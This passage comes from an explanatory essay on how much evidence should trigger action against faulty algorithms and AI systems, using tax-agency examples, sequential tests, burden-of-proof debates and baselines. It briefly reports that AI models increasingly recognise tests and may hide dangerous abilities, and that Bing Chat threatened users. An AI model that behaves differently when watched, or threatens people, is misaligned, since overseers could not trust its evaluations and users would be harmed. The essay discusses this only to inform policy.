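Waiting can save an operator from an expensive mistake, but more people may suffer in the meantime. Suppose the $2 million of harm would build up evenly over the year, and that a conclusive test would take a month and cost $20,000. The agency thinks there is a 60% chance that the fault is real. Abandoning the program now would cost $1 million. If the agency waits, it pays for the test, and if the fault is real it also pays for a month of harm (about $167,000) and then for abandoning the program:

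$20,000 + 0.6 × ($167,000 + $1,000,000) ≈ $720,000

Waiting leads to a smaller loss on average unless the probability is above about 84%. If the test took six months, it would never be worth waiting for, because half the harm would already have happened and the loss from abandoning the program would equal the harm that doing so could still prevent.

The agency can often avoid this choice with a temporary measure. Having inspectors check flags for a month while the test ran would cost about $8,000 and prevent most of that month's harm.

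A delay has this value only if somebody uses the time to collect better evidence, which the British police do not seem to have done. For advanced AI, developers may also learn less from further testing than they used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that harmless models pass a safety test 95% of the time. If half the dangerous models also pass, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 5.5%. If 90% of them pass because they recognise the test, the probability falls only to 9.5%. A developer could report a pass in both cases, but in the second it would barely justify less caution.

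### False alarms from repeated checks

Monitoring creates a problem that a single test does not have. Suppose the tax agency runs an independent test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the program has no fault, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

If agencies tested each month's data separately and suspended a program after any significant result, they would suspend nearly half of all sound programs every year. Testing all the data collected so far each month would reduce that to about one in five, because successive tests would share much of their data, but this is still four times the intended rate.

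The agency could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by 12. This would raise the required z from 1.96 to about 2.87 and lower the yearly chance of a false alarm to just under 5%, but the agency would also miss more real faults. With 500 honest taxpayers from each group a month, the chance that one month's test detects a three-point gap would fall from 34% to 9%.

A sequential test handles this better because it is designed for repeated checks. Say the agency accepts a false positive rate of 10% and wants to know if the real rate has risen to 13%. Each month, inspectors check a random sample of returns, including ones the program did not flag. The agency keeps a running score that starts at 1. For every honest taxpayer in the sample, it multiplies the score by 1.3 (13% divided by 10%) if the program flagged that person, and by 0.967 (87% divided by 90%) if it did not.

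If the true rate is 10%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the agency checks it. The agency can therefore act as soon as the score reaches 20, without waiting until the end of the year. For example, if the program wrongly flagged 22 of the first 100 honest taxpayers, the score would be about 23. The agency can also end the test and clear the program if the score falls to 0.2. If the true rate is 13%, the chance of wrongly clearing the program this way is at most one in five.

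Such a test would need roughly 330 honest taxpayers on average if the true rate is 10%, and 470 if it is 13%. A fixed-size test with similar error rates would need about 700. The agency has to choose the rates and the limits before it sees the data, because an official who can move a limit afterwards can get almost any result.

Fixed limits can also be simpler. *Measure*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends defining acceptable limits for a system's performance and the correction to make when it crosses them. It also suggests control limits, which are bounds around the normal range of a measurement. NIST leaves the numbers to each organisation. With bounds three standard errors on either side, a sound program tested monthly would set off a false alarm in about 3% of years. NIST's suggested responses to an alert include asking for human review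 and warning other users, which are sensible first steps because little is lost if the alarm is false.

The agency can tolerate many false alarms if each leads only to a cheap step. If every alarm led to a $20,000 retest, unnecessary retests of a sound program would cost about $12,000 a year. The agency could wait to pause the program until alarms occurred in two consecutive months, which would happen to a sound program in fewer than 3% of years.

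### Evidence before regulation

Lawmakers face a similar choice about whole industries, and people disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. Many researchers, investors and politicians want governments to wait for good evidence before imposing demanding rules. Casper and colleagues quote several of them, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado first wants to know the marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

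There are good arguments for requiring evidence before making a rule. A rule written for an imagined danger can impose large costs and miss the actual one. Rules are also hard to remove, so a bad one can last for years. And measuring marginal risk can prevent the common mistake of blaming a new system for harm that people were already causing without it.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the chatbot without publishing a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still describe that group in subtly worse terms.

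A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986. Nine successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28%, by the same reasoning used for road deaths.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more proof to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. Casper and colleagues warn against treating the people they quote as a single group.

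Most usefully, they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to introduce a process rule that would produce better evidence. They propose 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks, documenting how to shut them down and reporting incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also supports reporting by leading developers, because it would help researchers study the risks.

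Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, in an article that Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. This position fits the cost rule, under which a more burdensome policy requires a higher probability that the danger is real. A government that accepts it can still reward testing before release, require companies to publish more, and protect outside researchers who look for faults. It can also decide in advance how to respond to particular findings, as governments already do in parts of fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether a danger is real may still agree on what to do if a particular test finds it.

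Casper and colleagues are probably too optimistic about process rules. They describe the downside of registering models as practically negligible, which is about right for a single form. But the federal inventories and New York's hiring audits are also process rules. The inventories let agencies report that they had tested a system without publishing its error rate, and New York's law let employers decide that it did not cover them. A duty to document a system produces useful evidence only if it specifies which results the operator must report and somebody checks them.

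They have a better answer to the complaint that such duties lead to stricter regulation later. If stricter rules follow, it will be because lawmakers found the new information persuasive, and a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses. They also note that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents can make them lose a court case. New York employers have a similar reason to hide a bad audit. If every company has to keep the same records, a company that looks for problems is no longer at a disadvantage.

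### Precaution

Supporters of precaution would act before anyone has proved harm, especially if it could be severe or permanent. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", which they describe without recommending a policy. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

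Precaution is most justified when harm would come too suddenly for anyone to correct it. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before they detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting for some of the damage. The extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 follow the same logic, since an attack might be the first clear proof that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

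Precautions can also harm people, as a long ban on driverless cars might. A rule to avoid any serious risk is no help when both options carry one. Precaution works best when it leads to a limited step, such as pausing service during school travel times, as Austin asked Waymo to do.

Precautions also tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Nobody can count the attacks a safeguard prevents, so a useless one can look successful for years. An operator should therefore state at the start what evidence would lead it to remove a precaution, as Anthropic partly did for Opus 4.

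### Moving the burden of proof to the operator

A third approach requires the operator to justify a system before using it. Green (2021) proposes this for government algorithms. The agency must first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and that evidence supports any human oversight it relies on. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if it gets approval.

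In the British case, Green's proposal would have required police to measure how often their operators catch wrong matches before relying on those operators as a safeguard. He warns that without such evidence, human oversight policies let agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm their algorithms do.

One practical reason to put the burden on operators is that they have the system and the data, so they can usually test the system more cheaply than anyone else. Without that burden, an operator that benefits from uncertainty has little reason to test. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) adds that having to substantiate claims would slow companies slightly, which could give auditors and regulators "breathing room" to catch up.

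An operator cannot prove that a system has no fault, so the burden is fair only if somebody specifies how large a fault is acceptable. The smaller that limit is, the more data the operator needs. Suppose the tax program treats both groups alike, with a false positive rate of 10.5%. To have an 80% chance of showing, with the usual 95% interval, that any gap against the first group is below five percentage points, the agency would need about 590 honest taxpayers in each group. It would need about 3,700 in each group to show that the gap is below two points, and almost 15,000 to show that it is below one. A large agency could manage that, but a small town probably could not.

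A heavy burden of proof can keep useful systems out and favour large companies over small ones. Legislators could reduce this problem by asking for more proof when more is at stake. A program that sorts an agency's email should need less evidence than one that can stop somebody's benefits. Legislators could also let small operators rely on a shared test, as long as each one checks that its own conditions are similar to those of the test.

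Public approval also has limits. Voters may accept a system that harms a minority, or reject a good one because of a story about a bad one. Still, requiring approval would have given Amsterdam's elected council a decision to make before the pilot, whereas the city only informed the council.

Someone must also judge whether the operator has met the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check developers' decisions that a risk is acceptable before they release a model. If Anthropic has to prove that a model is safe but also decides what counts as proof, shifting the burden loses most of its benefit.

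Requiring the operator to justify the system seems the best of the three approaches when a system can seriously harm people who did not choose to use it. Even then, the evidence needed should depend on the consequences of acting, because a doubt that justifies delaying a new system for a month may not justify removing one that thousands of patients already depend on.

### People, earlier versions or a fixed minimum

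An operator that accepts the burden of proof still needs a baseline to compare the system with. When software replaces people, the natural baseline is their performance. Rejecting a program with a false positive rate of 12% would make little sense if the inspectors who would otherwise do the work have a rate of 15%. But the comparison is fair only if both handle similar cases and their errors are measured in the same way, which rarely happens. It can also set a low standard, especially for a group that the existing process treats badly.

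An earlier version of the same system is a better baseline for an update. OpenAI could compare the new GPT-4o with the old one, and return to the old one when the new one turned out worse. But comparing each update only with the version before it can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a company lets each update raise the false positive rate by up to one percentage point, because a change that small could easily be due to chance. After ten updates, the rate could rise from 10% to 20% without any update failing the test. The company can prevent this by also comparing each update with the original version.

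A fixed minimum does not have this problem, and it lets an operator know in advance what a regulator will accept. But it may have little relation to how well the alternatives perform. In the tax agency's case, a two-point limit would rule out the program, which has a three-point gap, and keep the inspectors, who have a seven-point gap, so a rule meant to protect the disadvantaged group would leave it worse off.

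The simplest solution is to use each baseline for a different decision. A comparison with people helps decide whether to switch to the software, and a fixed minimum shows whether the process needs correction, whether people or software run it. In this example, the agency should use the program because it cuts the gap by more than half, but the agency should also have a deadline for reducing the remaining three-point gap. If the program had failed and the inspectors had stayed, they should have faced the same deadline. Amsterdam applied its standard only to the software.

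An agency could also replace a bad algorithm with an improved version of the old process. It could retrain its staff, have a second person review difficult cases, or simplify the form that causes so many honest mistakes. An algorithm that beats a neglected process may not beat a process that has received the same money and attention.

### Whether software should meet a higher standard

In discussing Amsterdam, Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents. A wrongful investigation is equally unpleasant whether a caseworker or a program flagged the person. A city that removes a program for a fault it tolerates in its staff can increase the total number of mistakes.

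Supporters of a higher standard often reply that software operates on a larger scale. This is only partly convincing, because one hundred caseworkers who each wrongly flag ten people harm as many people as one program that wrongly flags 1,000. But caseworkers do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose an applicant applies to five employers, each of which would wrongly reject her one time in five. If the five decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about one in 3,000. If all five use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in five.

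Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this problem for general-purpose AI. A small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them. Even models that different companies developed separately may share weaknesses.

Scale also often makes software cheaper to correct. To correct 100 caseworkers, a city has to retrain or supervise each of them, but it can correct a program for everyone with one update. C is therefore often lower relative to H for software, so under the same rule the city should act sooner, on weaker evidence of a fault. That lower threshold does not justify rejecting software that makes fewer mistakes than people. Because a program is easy to repair, the city has reason to try fixing it before giving up on it.

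Automated decisions can also be harder to contest. A rejected job applicant may not know that a program was involved, and the employee who answers the phone may be unable to explain or change the result. Bengio and colleagues note that even researchers often cannot trace how a general-purpose model produces an output. But human decisions can be just as hard to trace. An interviewer may reject someone on a hunch and leave no record, whereas an auditor can rerun a program with one detail changed and see whether the result changes.

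The evidence needed therefore depends partly on whether people can challenge a decision. If the tax agency tells them that a program flagged their return, gives the reason and lets an official with real authority reverse the decision, some errors will do less damage. If appeals prevented 60% of the harm, H would fall from $2 million to $800,000, and having inspectors check every flag would be justified only at a probability of at least 12.5%, instead of 5%. An agency without a working appeal process should have to act on weaker evidence, because the people it wrongly flags have no other way to get the mistake corrected.
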